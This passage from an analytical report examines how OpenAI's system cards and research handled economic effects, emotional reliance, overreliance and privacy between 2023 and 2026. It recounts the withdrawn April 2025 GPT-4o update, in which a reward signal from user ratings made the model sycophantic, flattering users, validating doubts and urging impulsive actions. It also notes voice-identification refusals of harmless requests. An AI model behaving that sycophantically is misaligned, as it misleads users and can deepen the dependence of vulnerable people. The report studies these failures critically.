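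The paper itself lists most of the important criticisms. Its prompts contain everything the model needs to know, whereas real professionals often spend much of their time finding out what the client wants. Performance fell when the researchers supplied less context. The tasks exclude manual work and anything that requires proprietary software, conversation with colleagues or unwritten knowledge. The graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

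GDPval measures models' ability. From its scores, Patwardhan and colleagues calculated that experts could save time and money by trying a model first and doing the task themselves if the result was poor. They did not ask what employers would do with the savings, but they gave a good reason for measuring ability. New technologies can take decades to spread, so adoption and growth figures show an effect only after it has begun, while a test of ability can give earlier notice.

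This weakens one argument for leaving economics out of the cards, that nobody can test for it before launch. Nobody can measure job losses then, but OpenAI could report a GDPval score on launch day, just as it reports scores on virology questions. It in effect did this to promote GPT-5.2 in December 2025, when it announced that the model won or tied 70.9% of such comparisons with professionals. However, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to add safeguards if a model scores high on virology, and has no such requirement for a high GDPval score.

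### The Cunningham dispute

Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025, the month "How People Use ChatGPT" came out. The reason became public that December, when *WIRED* reported a dispute within the economic research team. Other articles retold the story, including eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* and Futurism's *Closed Book*.

According to eWeek, Cunningham wrote in an internal farewell message that the team faced a tension between conducting serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of the team had left. Futurism wrote that *WIRED*'s sources believed the company had become more guarded about publishing work that showed AI could be bad for the economy.

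Shortly after Cunningham's departure, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff in a memo that the company should not avoid "hard subjects". But he argued that because OpenAI was also putting the technology into the world, it should take responsibility for outcomes and build solutions as well as publish research. In its public reply, OpenAI defended the team's work as rigorous analysis that helped people understand AI's effects on the economy, including where disruption might arise, and said it had widened the team's scope since hiring a chief economist.

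The public evidence is second-hand. Cunningham wrote for colleagues, and most of the rest comes from unnamed sources. But he was well placed to judge, because he was describing his own team. According to his CV, he spent about a year in OpenAI's data science team and then worked in economic research from 2024 to 2025. He next joined METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI systems, and its staff page *Tom Cunningham* confirms that he co-authored the ChatGPT study.

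Kwon's memo and Cunningham's complaint are also more compatible than they seem. A company whose leaders feel responsible for solutions has a reason to hold back an alarming result until it can announce a remedy as well. Managers could do this in good faith, and a researcher waiting to publish would still experience it as suppression. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happened, because the complaint concerns papers that OpenAI did not release.

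### What OpenAI published in 2026

In OpenAI's main economic publication since then, *The AI jobs transition framework*, Richmond (2026) tries to sort almost every American job by its prospects. She begins by criticising the approach of "GPTs are GPTs" as too blunt to show which jobs will face disruption first. For example, in 2023 GPT-4 rated about 93% of court reporters' tasks as directly exposed. But in most jurisdictions the law still requires a person to certify each transcript, so a model that can write the transcript does not remove the job.

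Richmond therefore added two questions to exposure. The first is whether the work needs a human for physical, legal or personal reasons. The second is how much more of a service people would buy if it became cheaper (the elasticity of demand). Suppose AI lets each bookkeeper handle 10% more accounts and the price of bookkeeping falls by 10%. If customers then buy 15% more, an elasticity of −1.5, firms need about 5% more bookkeepers. If customers buy only 3% more, firms need about 6% fewer.

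The answers divide 921 occupations into four groups. Richmond compared the groups by how much of their working time AI could affect, how much of that time already showed up in ChatGPT use, and how much unemployment had risen between early 2024 and early 2026.

| Group | Share of jobs | Working time AI could affect | Working time matched by ChatGPT use | Rise in unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
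| High automation risk, such as bookkeepers | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% | 0.3 points |
| Will reorganise, perhaps with fewer workers, such as HR specialists | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% | 0.3 points |
| May grow with AI, such as software developers | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% | 0.3 points |
| Less immediate change, such as teachers | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% | 0.6 points |

Richmond regarded the ChatGPT data as validating the framework because use was highest where automation risk was highest. The table supports this only weakly, since ChatGPT use is almost the same in the group most likely to lose jobs (23.8%) as in the group most likely to gain them (22.7%). Use distinguishes exposed occupations from less exposed ones, but the 2023 method could already do that. The unemployment figures add no support, since the rate rose by 0.3 points in all three exposed groups.

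The demand figures are the weakest part of the analysis. OpenAI's economists used a model from the company's GPT-5.4 series to estimate each occupation's demand elasticity. Richmond called the results largely consistent with published research, but her estimates for teachers run from −0.3 to −0.45, while the study she cited for comparison found −0.72. She described the values as approximations, identified elasticity as the least directly observed part of the framework, and warned that the four groups are not forecasts of job losses.

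Richmond assigned unemployed people to groups by their most recent occupation, so the unemployment table leaves out graduates who have never had a job. She did not discuss this gap. If AI were reducing the hiring of beginners, part of the effect would not appear in the table.

Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) reported that people in the most vulnerable jobs used AI for about three times as many relevant tasks as people in safer jobs, but Richmond had not observed any user's occupation. She had matched the content of messages to occupational tasks, so a question about bookkeeping counted towards bookkeepers regardless of who asked it.

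Three months later, OpenAI's own economists published *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), a study of more than 800,000 work messages from American users who had given their job when they signed up for ChatGPT's business version. Most messages, 61.5%, were generic, such as help with an email. Another 21.8% concerned the user's own occupation, and 16.8% concerned somebody else's. Of the non-generic messages, 43.5% were about another occupation's tasks. Calculating financial data was among the three most common finance tasks in every group outside finance, so much of the "bookkeeping" in the April data may have come from people in sales or marketing.

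Chin and Richmond presented this as workers expanding what they can do. It can also mean less work for specialists, because a marketer who fixes the website with ChatGPT no longer calls the web developer. Chin and Richmond acknowledged that they could not say which occupations would gain or lose jobs. Their categories are also rough. They matched 70.8% of marketers' "customer experience" messages to the activity of discussing goods or services with customers, but those messages could easily be ordinary marketing copy.

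Other publications followed during the year:

- A European version of the jobs study, OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework for the EU*, covers more than 2,600 occupations. It puts a smaller share of jobs than in the United States in the group most open to automation and a larger share in the group that will reorganise. The American label "high automation risk" became "higher automation potential".
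- In September, OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) followed up the July study and looked at which borrowed tasks became a regular part of people's work.
- In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) announced a public dataset on 165 kinds of work activity in nearly 100 countries.
- In November, OpenAI and Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, published a study of freelance demand. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, the page announcing it, reported shifting demand and larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects.

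The freelance study comes closest to the harm described in 2023, because it examines what clients pay people to do. A larger budget for AI projects benefits the freelancers who win them, but it is little evidence of what happens to those whose old kind of work clients no longer need. Upwork also has an interest in presenting freelancing favourably.

None of the 2026 studies assesses a particular model before its release. OpenAI separately reports how much AI speeds up its own research, but those reports don't cover effects on other people's jobs.

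### Research or advocacy

Some of what OpenAI has published since December 2025 fits Cunningham's description. It filed the web pages for the April framework and the September follow-up under "Global Affairs", the name of its public-policy department. The April page, *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (OpenAI, 2026), states in a heading that early evidence does not show a simple displacement pattern. In his preface to the framework, Chatterji listed developing and deploying more advanced models among the ways OpenAI was helping people to prepare. *AI会带来失业？* ("Will AI bring unemployment?"), a Chinese news article by 杨, reports that he told central bankers at the European Central Bank's annual forum that the feared mass loss of jobs had not happened.

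Other evidence counts against the charge. OpenAI published a table that puts 42% of American jobs in groups facing either automation or possible staff cuts, which a company that wanted only to reassure people would be unlikely to do. Richmond criticised the method that made OpenAI's economic research famous. Outsiders can use the October dataset to look for patterns that OpenAI's own economists might prefer not to stress, although OpenAI chose the categories.

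Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effects on the American labour market so far appeared small and somewhat mixed. They completed most of their analysis in June 2026. Chatterji's reassuring remarks about the present are therefore close to what economists with no commercial stake in AI were finding at the time. The weakness in OpenAI's output is the company's reluctance to say what could happen next.

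Anthropic, which has much the same commercial interest, has published more on that. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models three paths to 2030. In the mildest, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. In the most extreme, the economy grows by 15% a year, workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. These results put numbers on the harm, though they depend heavily on assumptions about how fast AI improves and are no more tied to a model's release than OpenAI's studies are. Korinek and colleagues thanked Cunningham, among others, for comments.

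The programme can also be judged against OpenAI's 2023 promises of worker experiments, surveys and access for outside researchers. The October dataset partly provides the promised access. GDPval compares models with professionals, but the savings it reports for professionals who use a model are calculated rather than measured in a trial. The studies from Chatterji's team rely mostly on message counts, which OpenAI can collect without asking workers or employers anything.

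## 2024 to 2026: from overreliance to emotional reliance

The overreliance section of the GPT-4 card dealt mostly with misplaced trust and lost skills, and mentioned attachment to the model only in its advice to developers. Since 2024 OpenAI has run a randomised trial on attachment, built a test for it and reported scores in several system cards, but has published very little on misplaced trust and lost skills.

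### What testers said to GPT-4o

OpenAI discussed emotional reliance in a case study in the GPT-4o system card of August 2024. GPT-4o could hold a spoken conversation, and it answered in about a third of a second on average, roughly as fast as a person. During red teaming and internal tests, OpenAI noticed people talking to the model as if they were forming a bond with it, for example by saying "This is our last day together." OpenAI considered these instances benign but saw a need for research on how such effects develop over longer periods.

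OpenAI thought a relationship with a chatbot might help a lonely person, but might also reduce someone's need for human company and so affect healthy relationships. A smaller concern was that long use might change what people expect of one another, because GPT-4o lets users interrupt it at any moment, which would be rude between people.

At this point OpenAI still treated attachment and misplaced trust together. It warned that a lifelike voice could make false statements more convincing and lead to "increasingly miscalibrated trust". It also wrote that a model which completes tasks and remembers details about the user makes a compelling product but could lead to over-reliance and dependence. OpenAI then said it intended to study emotional reliance further, but it made no such commitment about trust.

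### The OpenAI and MIT studies

OpenAI kept that promise. On 21 March 2025 it announced two studies with the MIT Media Lab in *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT*, which it filed as research and did not attach to any model's card. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment, and one researcher described the work as "going into the darkness trying to see what you find". One of the OpenAI researchers on the studies was Michael Lampe, whom the company had credited in 2023 with analysing overreliance.

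#### Conversations on ChatGPT

The larger study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), looked for emotional conversations in ordinary use without having anyone read them. The researchers prompted a language model to act as a classifier and answer narrow questions, such as whether the assistant had called the user by a pet name. Five broad classifiers first checked for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, dependence or problematic use. If any of these gave a positive result, up to twenty more specific classifiers followed. The team ran about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million conversations.

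The researchers concentrated on Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's spoken version, because they expected speech to encourage emotional use. They compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day. Most of the roughly 6,000 power users who mainly used English almost never triggered any given classifier for signs of emotional use. The rate rose steeply within the most emotional tenth, and a few people triggered the classifier in more than half of their conversations. Over three months, most power users changed little, but some small groups became more emotional in their use and others became less so.

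The team also surveyed users and received 4,076 responses. Only a minority of either group considered ChatGPT a friend, though power users did so slightly more often. Users who considered it a friend were also more likely to show affection for it in conversation. This agreement between the survey and the classifiers is some evidence that the classifiers detected something real, but it is based on only about 400 people, who had chosen to respond.

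#### The randomised trial

The two teams could not tell from usage records whether the chatbot had changed anyone, so they also ran an experiment. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study, and asked them to use a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral and professional voice, or a more expressive and engaging voice. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss personal topics, such as what they were most grateful for, non-personal topics, or whatever they liked. This made nine groups of about 109 people each.

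Participants filled in standard questionnaires on four outcomes:

| Outcome | Scale | People who used the chatbot longer each day | Voice compared with text, at the same amount of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | Lonelier | Less lonely |
| Socialising with other people | 0 to 5 | Socialised less | No clear difference |
| Emotional dependence, such as distress when unable to use the chatbot | 1 to 5 | More dependent | Less dependent |
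| Problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use | 1 to 5 | More problematic | Less problematic |

The advantage of voice shrank as daily use rose. At high use, the neutral-voice group socialised less and had more problematic use than the text group. People who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics, which people worried about AI companionship would not expect.

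The finding about heavy use received the most attention, but the experiment supports it least. The researchers assigned the voice and the topic at random, but participants decided how long to talk. Most did little more than the study required, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, while the heaviest user averaged almost 28. People who were already less sociable tended to use the chatbot more, so some of the link between heavy use and isolation may have existed before the study began. The link was also modest. The correlation between total use and change in socialising was −0.217, so use accounts for about 5% of the variation between people.

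The voice results show that such a link can mislead. In ordinary use, most of the classifiers triggered three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, where the researchers assigned people to voice or text, text conversations were more emotional. Phang and colleagues concluded that people looking for emotional engagement probably choose voice. Similarly, people who are becoming dependent may choose long sessions.

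The trial had other weaknesses, most of which the researchers acknowledged. It had no group without a chatbot, so they could not tell whether the small average falls in loneliness and socialising came from ChatGPT or from the holidays and the season. Four weeks may be too short for attachment to form. Participants reported their own feelings and were assigned topics and voices they might never have chosen, though people assigned a voice could still type. More than 60% of the recruits did not finish, and those who left may have differed from those who stayed. Still, the trial investigated a societal risk far better than anything OpenAI had reported in the GPT-4 card, and the researchers published results that were inconvenient for the company.

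One exploratory result connects attachment with the older idea of overreliance. Participants who reported trusting ChatGPT more also reported greater emotional dependence and more problematic use. However, the questionnaire measured only how much people trusted ChatGPT, not whether its answers warranted that trust.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

Five weeks after publishing these studies, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was noticeably more sycophantic (it told users what they wanted to hear). OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company completed the release on Friday 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday it had decided the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the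 model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

Part of the cause was what OpenAI had rewarded in training. In reinforcement learning, reward signals score a model's replies, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more common. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal that held sycophancy in check. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse.

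OpenAI also explained why its checks had not prevented the release:

- The automated tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some of the expert testers who chatted with the model said that it "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style.
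- The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user.

OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no test for it in the release process. It was also researching emotional reliance, but wrote that this work had not "yet become part of the deployment process". Managers therefore had to weigh good scores against a few testers' unease. They relied on the scores, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision.

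User preference is a poor check for faults like sycophancy. Most people are offended by a dangerous recipe, but they usually enjoy flattery, and someone growing dependent on a chatbot may rate it very highly. The more OpenAI relied on user approval, the less likely it was to notice the problem. Sycophancy also contributes to both overreliance and emotional reliance, because a model that agrees with users' mistakes gives them no reason to check and is pleasant to talk to.

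OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about hallucination, deception, reliability and personality block a launch, even when it could not measure them perfectly. It had previously used its hallucination and deception tests mainly to track progress. It also said it would announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the change to be minor, and the update had no system card because OpenAI publishes them only for what it calls big new launches. Anyone who searches only the cards will therefore miss the clearest case of OpenAI releasing a model that could foster unhealthy attachment.

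OpenAI said it had not seen people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice as much a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. The release process had not focused on it, but OpenAI already knew about the possibility. It had raised the possibility in the GPT-4o card nine months before, and the two studies had appeared in March.

### The October 2025 test

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and wrote in the model's system card that it was working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress. In *Helping people when they need it most*, a post published after the launch, OpenAI said GPT-5 had meaningfully improved at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. The company also admitted that its safeguards sometimes failed in sensitive situations, and named long conversations as an area to strengthen.

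OpenAI published the scores on 27 October, in the addendum to the GPT-5 card. The new emotional-reliance test checks that the model does not produce content that breaks OpenAI's policies on "unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT". A language model grades each reply, and the score is the share that stays within policy. The version of GPT-5 that ChatGPT used by default in August scored 0.507, and the version that replaced it on 3 October scored 0.976. The score on a new test for delusions, psychosis and mania rose from 0.273 to 0.926.

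The August figure means that OpenAI had released GPT-5 without a measurement that would have revealed a serious weakness, three months after explaining how it had missed sycophancy. It does not mean that GPT-5 encouraged dependence in half of all conversations, because OpenAI had built the test from cases that its models handled badly, and warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

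OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave a longer explanation the same day. The policy distinguishes healthy engagement from signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI trained the model to encourage contact with other people. In one sample conversation, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people, and the model answers that it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them".

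More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped by writing ideal replies, analysing the model's answers, rating their safety and advising on the approach. They belong to a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries. OpenAI reported three estimates of the improvement on emotional reliance:

| Method | Compared with | Result for the October model |
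|---|---|---|
| Automated grading of more than 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5 of August 2025 | Replies outside policy fell from 49.3% to 2.4% |
| Estimate from recent live use | GPT-5 of August 2025 | About 80% fewer replies that fell short |
| Clinicians' ratings of 507 replies to difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |

Failures fell by about 95% on the automated test, more than twice the reduction the clinicians saw. The comparison is not exact, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o and the test compared it with the earlier GPT-5. But there is good reason to give the clinicians' figure more weight, because OpenAI used the same detailed guides to train the model's responses and to track its performance. The automated score therefore partly measures how well the model learned the grading criteria. The clinicians could notice faults that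 the guides leave out, though they agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time on what counted as a good reply.

OpenAI also estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Out of 500 million weekly users, the number OpenAI had given in April, 0.15% would be 750,000 people. The company called the estimate provisional and said that catching enough cases of a rare problem means accepting some false alarms. The estimate also covers only attachment that shows in what people write. Still, it is the first estimate of the size of this risk that OpenAI has published with a model release, and the GPT-4 card had no comparable estimate for overreliance.

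### Whether the test became standard

In the October post, OpenAI said it was adding emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future releases, and the next cards included it. In the GPT-5.1 card, OpenAI also reported measurements from live use, which can show changes in how people behave. It said it makes the test difficult by using conversations that are usually very long and whose earlier turns contain bad replies from past models. The test therefore checks whether a model will correct course after an unhealthy pattern has begun, which is much closer to how dependence grows than a single question would be.

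In the GPT-5.5 Instant system card, OpenAI described a further version of the test in which a simulated user holds a long conversation with the model and can respond to what it has just written. This addresses a shortcoming of fixed tests. The first score on the original test was 0.976, which left almost no room to show progress.

Mowshowitz saw no improvement in GPT-5.5 on the measures for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and added that they track only whether the model broke the policy. His objection is fair, because a reply can follow every rule and still do nothing to make a dependent person less dependent. In March 2025, OpenAI's researchers had asked whether anyone could find a measure of single conversations that predicts long-term effects on users. A score for policy violations could be such a measure, but OpenAI would have to compare it with what happens to people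 over time to find out.

In the GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026, emotional reliance is one of six categories in the tests for users under 18, along with sexual content, self-harm, eating disorders, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. Under OpenAI's stricter rules for these users, the model should not engage in romantic roleplay or present itself as a substitute for real relationships, and it should encourage teenagers who show signs of needing support to contact parents, teachers, counsellors or other trusted people. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, though its gain on emotional reliance was not among the largest. OpenAI ran these tests with its protections for under-18s switched on but runs the general tests on the model alone, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

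The card still states that the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. But when OpenAI discusses Astra's results for users in general, it singles out conversations about self-harm and violence and does not comment on emotional reliance. For adults, emotional reliance therefore has at most a row in the general table of difficult prompts. That is a step back from October 2025, when it had a definition, an estimate of how many people it affected and ratings by clinicians. The trial participants were adults with an average age of about 40, and the older ones were slightly more likely to become dependent.

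### Unchecked trust and lost skills

OpenAI still publishes evidence on how often its models are wrong. The October addendum, for example, includes results for SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand factual questions with short answers. The August model answered 46% correctly and hallucinated on 49%, while the October model answered 44% correctly and hallucinated on 52%. The update made ChatGPT much safer for people at risk of attachment but slightly less reliable on facts. The addendum measures attachment and errors, but not how people respond to errors.

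That missing number cannot be calculated from the other two. Suppose a model gets 10 out of 100 answers wrong and a careful user notices 6 of the mistakes, so 4 get through. A better model gets only 5 wrong, but the user has learned to trust it, checks less often and notices one mistake in ten, so an average of 4.5 get through. The error rate has halved, but the user acts on slightly more false answers than before, and the share of mistakes they accept has risen from 40% to 90%. OpenAI described this mechanism in 2023, when it expected overreliance to grow as models became more accurate.

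The argument has a limit, because a user cannot accept more mistakes than the model makes. If only 1 answer in 1,000 were wrong, the damage per question would be small even for someone who never checked. But people ask more questions, and more important ones, of a model they trust. Accuracy also does not protect skills. Someone who stops practising because the answers are nearly always right may lose the ability faster than someone whose assistant often fails.

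*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same case for measuring the problem. Lama Ahmad, one of its seventeen authors, worked at OpenAI and had also contributed to the studies with MIT. The paper defines overreliance as a behavior, such as accepting a wrong answer or handing over a decision one should have kept. It treats trust as an attitude and dependence as a habit that builds up over time. By these definitions, the MIT trial measured trust and emotional dependence, but not overreliance.

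The paper also helps to explain why reliance is hard to quantify. Researchers used to study machines that gave one recommendation, which a person could accept or reject. They counted how often people switched to the machine's answer, or measured how far people moved towards it. If someone guesses 100, the machine suggests 200 and the person settles on 150, they have moved halfway. Reliance is rarely this easy to measure in a conversation with ChatGPT. Over twenty messages, a user may adopt the structure of an answer, reject one of its facts and absorb its framing of the question. Some questions, such as whether to leave a job, may also have no correct answer to compare with.

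Ibrahim and colleagues propose several ways round this. Researchers could plant errors in a model's answers and see how many people catch them, record whether users open the sources, or return days later to see how a decision turned out. They report no such results for ChatGPT users. Their own evidence is a count of cases in the AI Incident Database where three language models agreed that a person had relied on an AI system without adequate checking. The number of these cases has risen, but so has the use of AI. They accept that evidence of harm is limited, which they say is partly because good measures are lacking.

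Beyond that paper, OpenAI does not appear to have published anything since 2023 that measures how often users accept ChatGPT's mistakes, how well they supervise it or whether they lose skills. The closest is "GenAI as an Exoskeleton", a 2024 paper that Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI co-wrote. It reports an experiment on knowledge workers who used AI for skills that were new to them, so it could not measure the loss of existing skills.

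The neglect extends beyond OpenAI. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched seven model developers' documentation from 2022 to 2025 for safety-related words and found that loss of skill and addiction were "distinctly underplayed". They also searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences. Among about 18,000 papers from 2025, they found ten on threats to cognitive or mental health and none on loss of skill.

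Their search of OpenAI's documents is less reliable than these totals. It covered only GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, so it left out the GPT-4o card and the October addendum, where OpenAI had written most about attachment. Their search terms include "over-reliance", and a literal search for that would miss the GPT-4 card's "Overreliance" section. Their result is probably right about loss of skill and too harsh on OpenAI's coverage of attachment.

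They suggest that the neglect is partly because companies have little commercial incentive to encourage people to use their products less, and partly because psychological harm is less tangible than a violent image. The second reason applies less to attachment than they imply. Attachment often shows in the conversation itself, for example in a pet name or a confession of loneliness, so OpenAI could write a policy, collect difficult examples and have a model grade the replies.

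Loss of skill does not show in the conversation, but researchers have measured it by testing people without the AI. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants judged news better with an AI's help, but their unaided ability to spot fake items declined, while their ability to recognise real ones held steady. The paper also cites a study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer on their own after using an AI tool.

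OpenAI could run a short version of such an experiment before a launch. It would need a few hundred volunteers and a set of questions that the new model is known to get wrong, with the same questions used for the previous model. OpenAI had already run a large study of how persuasive GPT-4o is, and a month-long study of 981 people to learn whether talking to ChatGPT made them lonely.

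## 2023 to 2026: privacy and conventional weapons as tests and rules

OpenAI could turn privacy and conventional weapons into refusal tests and usage rules fairly easily, because a request for a stranger's address or for help with a bomb shows up in a single conversation, where a model can refuse it. Job and skill losses do not show up that way. In the GPT-4 card, privacy had its own section, about the danger that someone could identify a private person by combining scattered facts, while conventional weapons had a footnote.

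### Photographs, places and voices

GPT-4V raised a simpler version of the privacy problem, because a photograph can identify someone by itself. OpenAI tested whether the model would name people in public collections of celebrity faces, pictures of members of Congress, and photographs of employees, who stood in for private individuals. After training, the model refused more than 98% of these requests, and its accuracy at naming people fell to 0%. The accuracy tests offered five possible answers, so random guessing would have scored about 20%. The 0% score suggests that the model declined to answer rather than failed to recognise the faces.

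The refusals were a drawback for blind testers of the Be My Eyes app, who wanted to know what they and the people they met looked like, as sighted people can learn from a mirror or a glance. OpenAI was working on a way for the app to describe faces without naming anyone.

OpenAI also tested whether GPT-4V could tell where a photograph was taken. In most cases it could get no closer than the city, which OpenAI said made it less likely that someone could find a person's precise location "via the model alone". But the 2023 worry was about a user who already has other information, and a city, an employer's name and a photograph of a front door may be enough to find someone. The finding was also out of date by April 2025, when ChatGPT users were sharing examples of o3 naming particular restaurants and bars from small details in their pictures.

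For GPT-4o, the risk was that the model would identify people by their voices. OpenAI trained it to refuse such requests unless the words identified the speaker. If someone recites "four score and seven years ago", the model should name Abraham Lincoln, but it should not name a celebrity who is reading out a random sentence. The rate of correct refusals rose from 0.83 in an early version to 0.98 in the released one. The rate of correct answers about famous quotations rose from 0.70 to 0.83, so the released model still wrongly refused about one harmless request in six. Reporting both figures was good practice, since a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score for correct refusals.

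Identifying a person from their face or voice takes one step of inference, so neither test examined the longer chains of inference that had concerned OpenAI in 2023.

### Assembling a profile from the web

OpenAI came closest to testing the original risk in February 2025, when it released deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web in many steps and writes a report with citations. The privacy section of OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) closely follows the GPT-4 card's 2023 argument. Addresses, phone numbers, hobbies and family ties may each reveal little, but together they can give "an unexpectedly comprehensive view" of someone's life. The danger had become more practical since the GPT-4 card, because deep research could find the facts itself.

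OpenAI had long trained its models to refuse requests for a private person's home address, even one available online. For deep research it also revised its policies on personal data, wrote new training examples, added a blocklist and monitored use after release. It then tested the model on 55 prompts written by hand and 200 generated by computer:

| Prompts | "Rails free" version | Released version |
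|---|---|---|
| 55 written by hand | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 200 generated by computer | 0.78 | 0.98 |

OpenAI did not define "rails free", but it presumably means a version without the added safeguards. The released version failed about two of the 55 handwritten prompts, while the "rails free" version failed about 17.

This is good evidence that the safeguards changed the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show how well they protect a person whom somebody is determined to find. The score measures whether a reply followed OpenAI's policy. Someone who cannot get a full profile in one request might ask separate questions, each harmless by itself, about a person's employer, running club and home town, and combine the answers.

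OpenAI also did not report how well deep research could profile someone if it did comply. The same card's section on false statements included a similar measure, in which deep research correctly answered 86% of a set of factual questions about people, compared with 50% for GPT-4o. Some answers were marked wrong only because deep research had found newer information than the test set contained, such as a well-known person's additional children. OpenAI correctly treated this as an improvement in accuracy, but it is also a threat to anyone who is the subject of an unwelcome search.

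OpenAI could have measured the threat by asking the "rails free" version to find out all it could about each of a group of volunteers, then having them mark what was true. That would have given figures for recall and precision, which the GPT-4 card lacked.

Outside researchers had already shown that language models can infer personal details from what people write. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave models people's Reddit comments and asked them to infer details such as the writer's location, income and sex. GPT-4 did best, with about 85% of its first guesses correct. The study tested what models could infer, whereas OpenAI's privacy scores mostly measure what its models will refuse.

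### The personal-data score

By late 2025, OpenAI's standard table of difficult requests included a row for personal data. The row appeared in the GPT-5.1 card in November and the GPT-5.2 card in December.

| Model | Score in the GPT-5.1 card | Score in the GPT-5.2 card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.966 | Not included |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 1.000 | 1.000 |
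| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Not included | 0.966 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | Not included | 1.000 |

GPT-5.1 Thinking fell from a perfect score to 0.931 in a month. OpenAI warns that it tests the latest version of each older model and that results vary between runs. It did not publish the number of test cases, but the test may have been small, since a model that passes 27 of 29 cases scores 0.931 and one that passes 28 scores 0.966. If the test had 29 cases, or a small multiple of that, one or two replies would account for each difference in the table.

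OpenAI then dropped the row on personal data. It is not among the eight rows of disallowed content in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), published on 3 March. It is also missing from the GPT-5.4 Thinking card published two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) published in April, and the GPT-5.6 update published in August.

OpenAI may have dropped the personal-data test because the scores were close to perfect and the test no longer seemed useful. But it kept the row on extremism in the GPT-5.4 card, although all three models in the table scored 1.000. OpenAI gave no reason beside the tables that no longer included personal data. In the GPT-5.5 card, by contrast, it wrote that it had removed two sets of image tests, on illicit requests and on planning attacks, because its other tests already measured those harms.

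### Training data and agents

One sentence about privacy has stayed nearly the same since August 2024, when OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4o card that it used "advanced data filtering processes to reduce personal information from training data". The same words appear in its cards for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5, and in the August update for GPT-5.6. OpenAI does not say in any of these documents what it counts as personal information, how much the filters remove or how much they miss.

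The sentence is part of a standard paragraph about training data sources that the cards repeat from model to model. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scored OpenAI 0 on disclosing how it acquires data, based on the version of that paragraph in the o3 and o4-mini card.

In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI cut the paragraph to a single sentence, with a clause on reducing personal information. The longer version stated that the training data included information that users "provide or generate", which many ChatGPT users would want to know. The Astra card's section on training data omits this.

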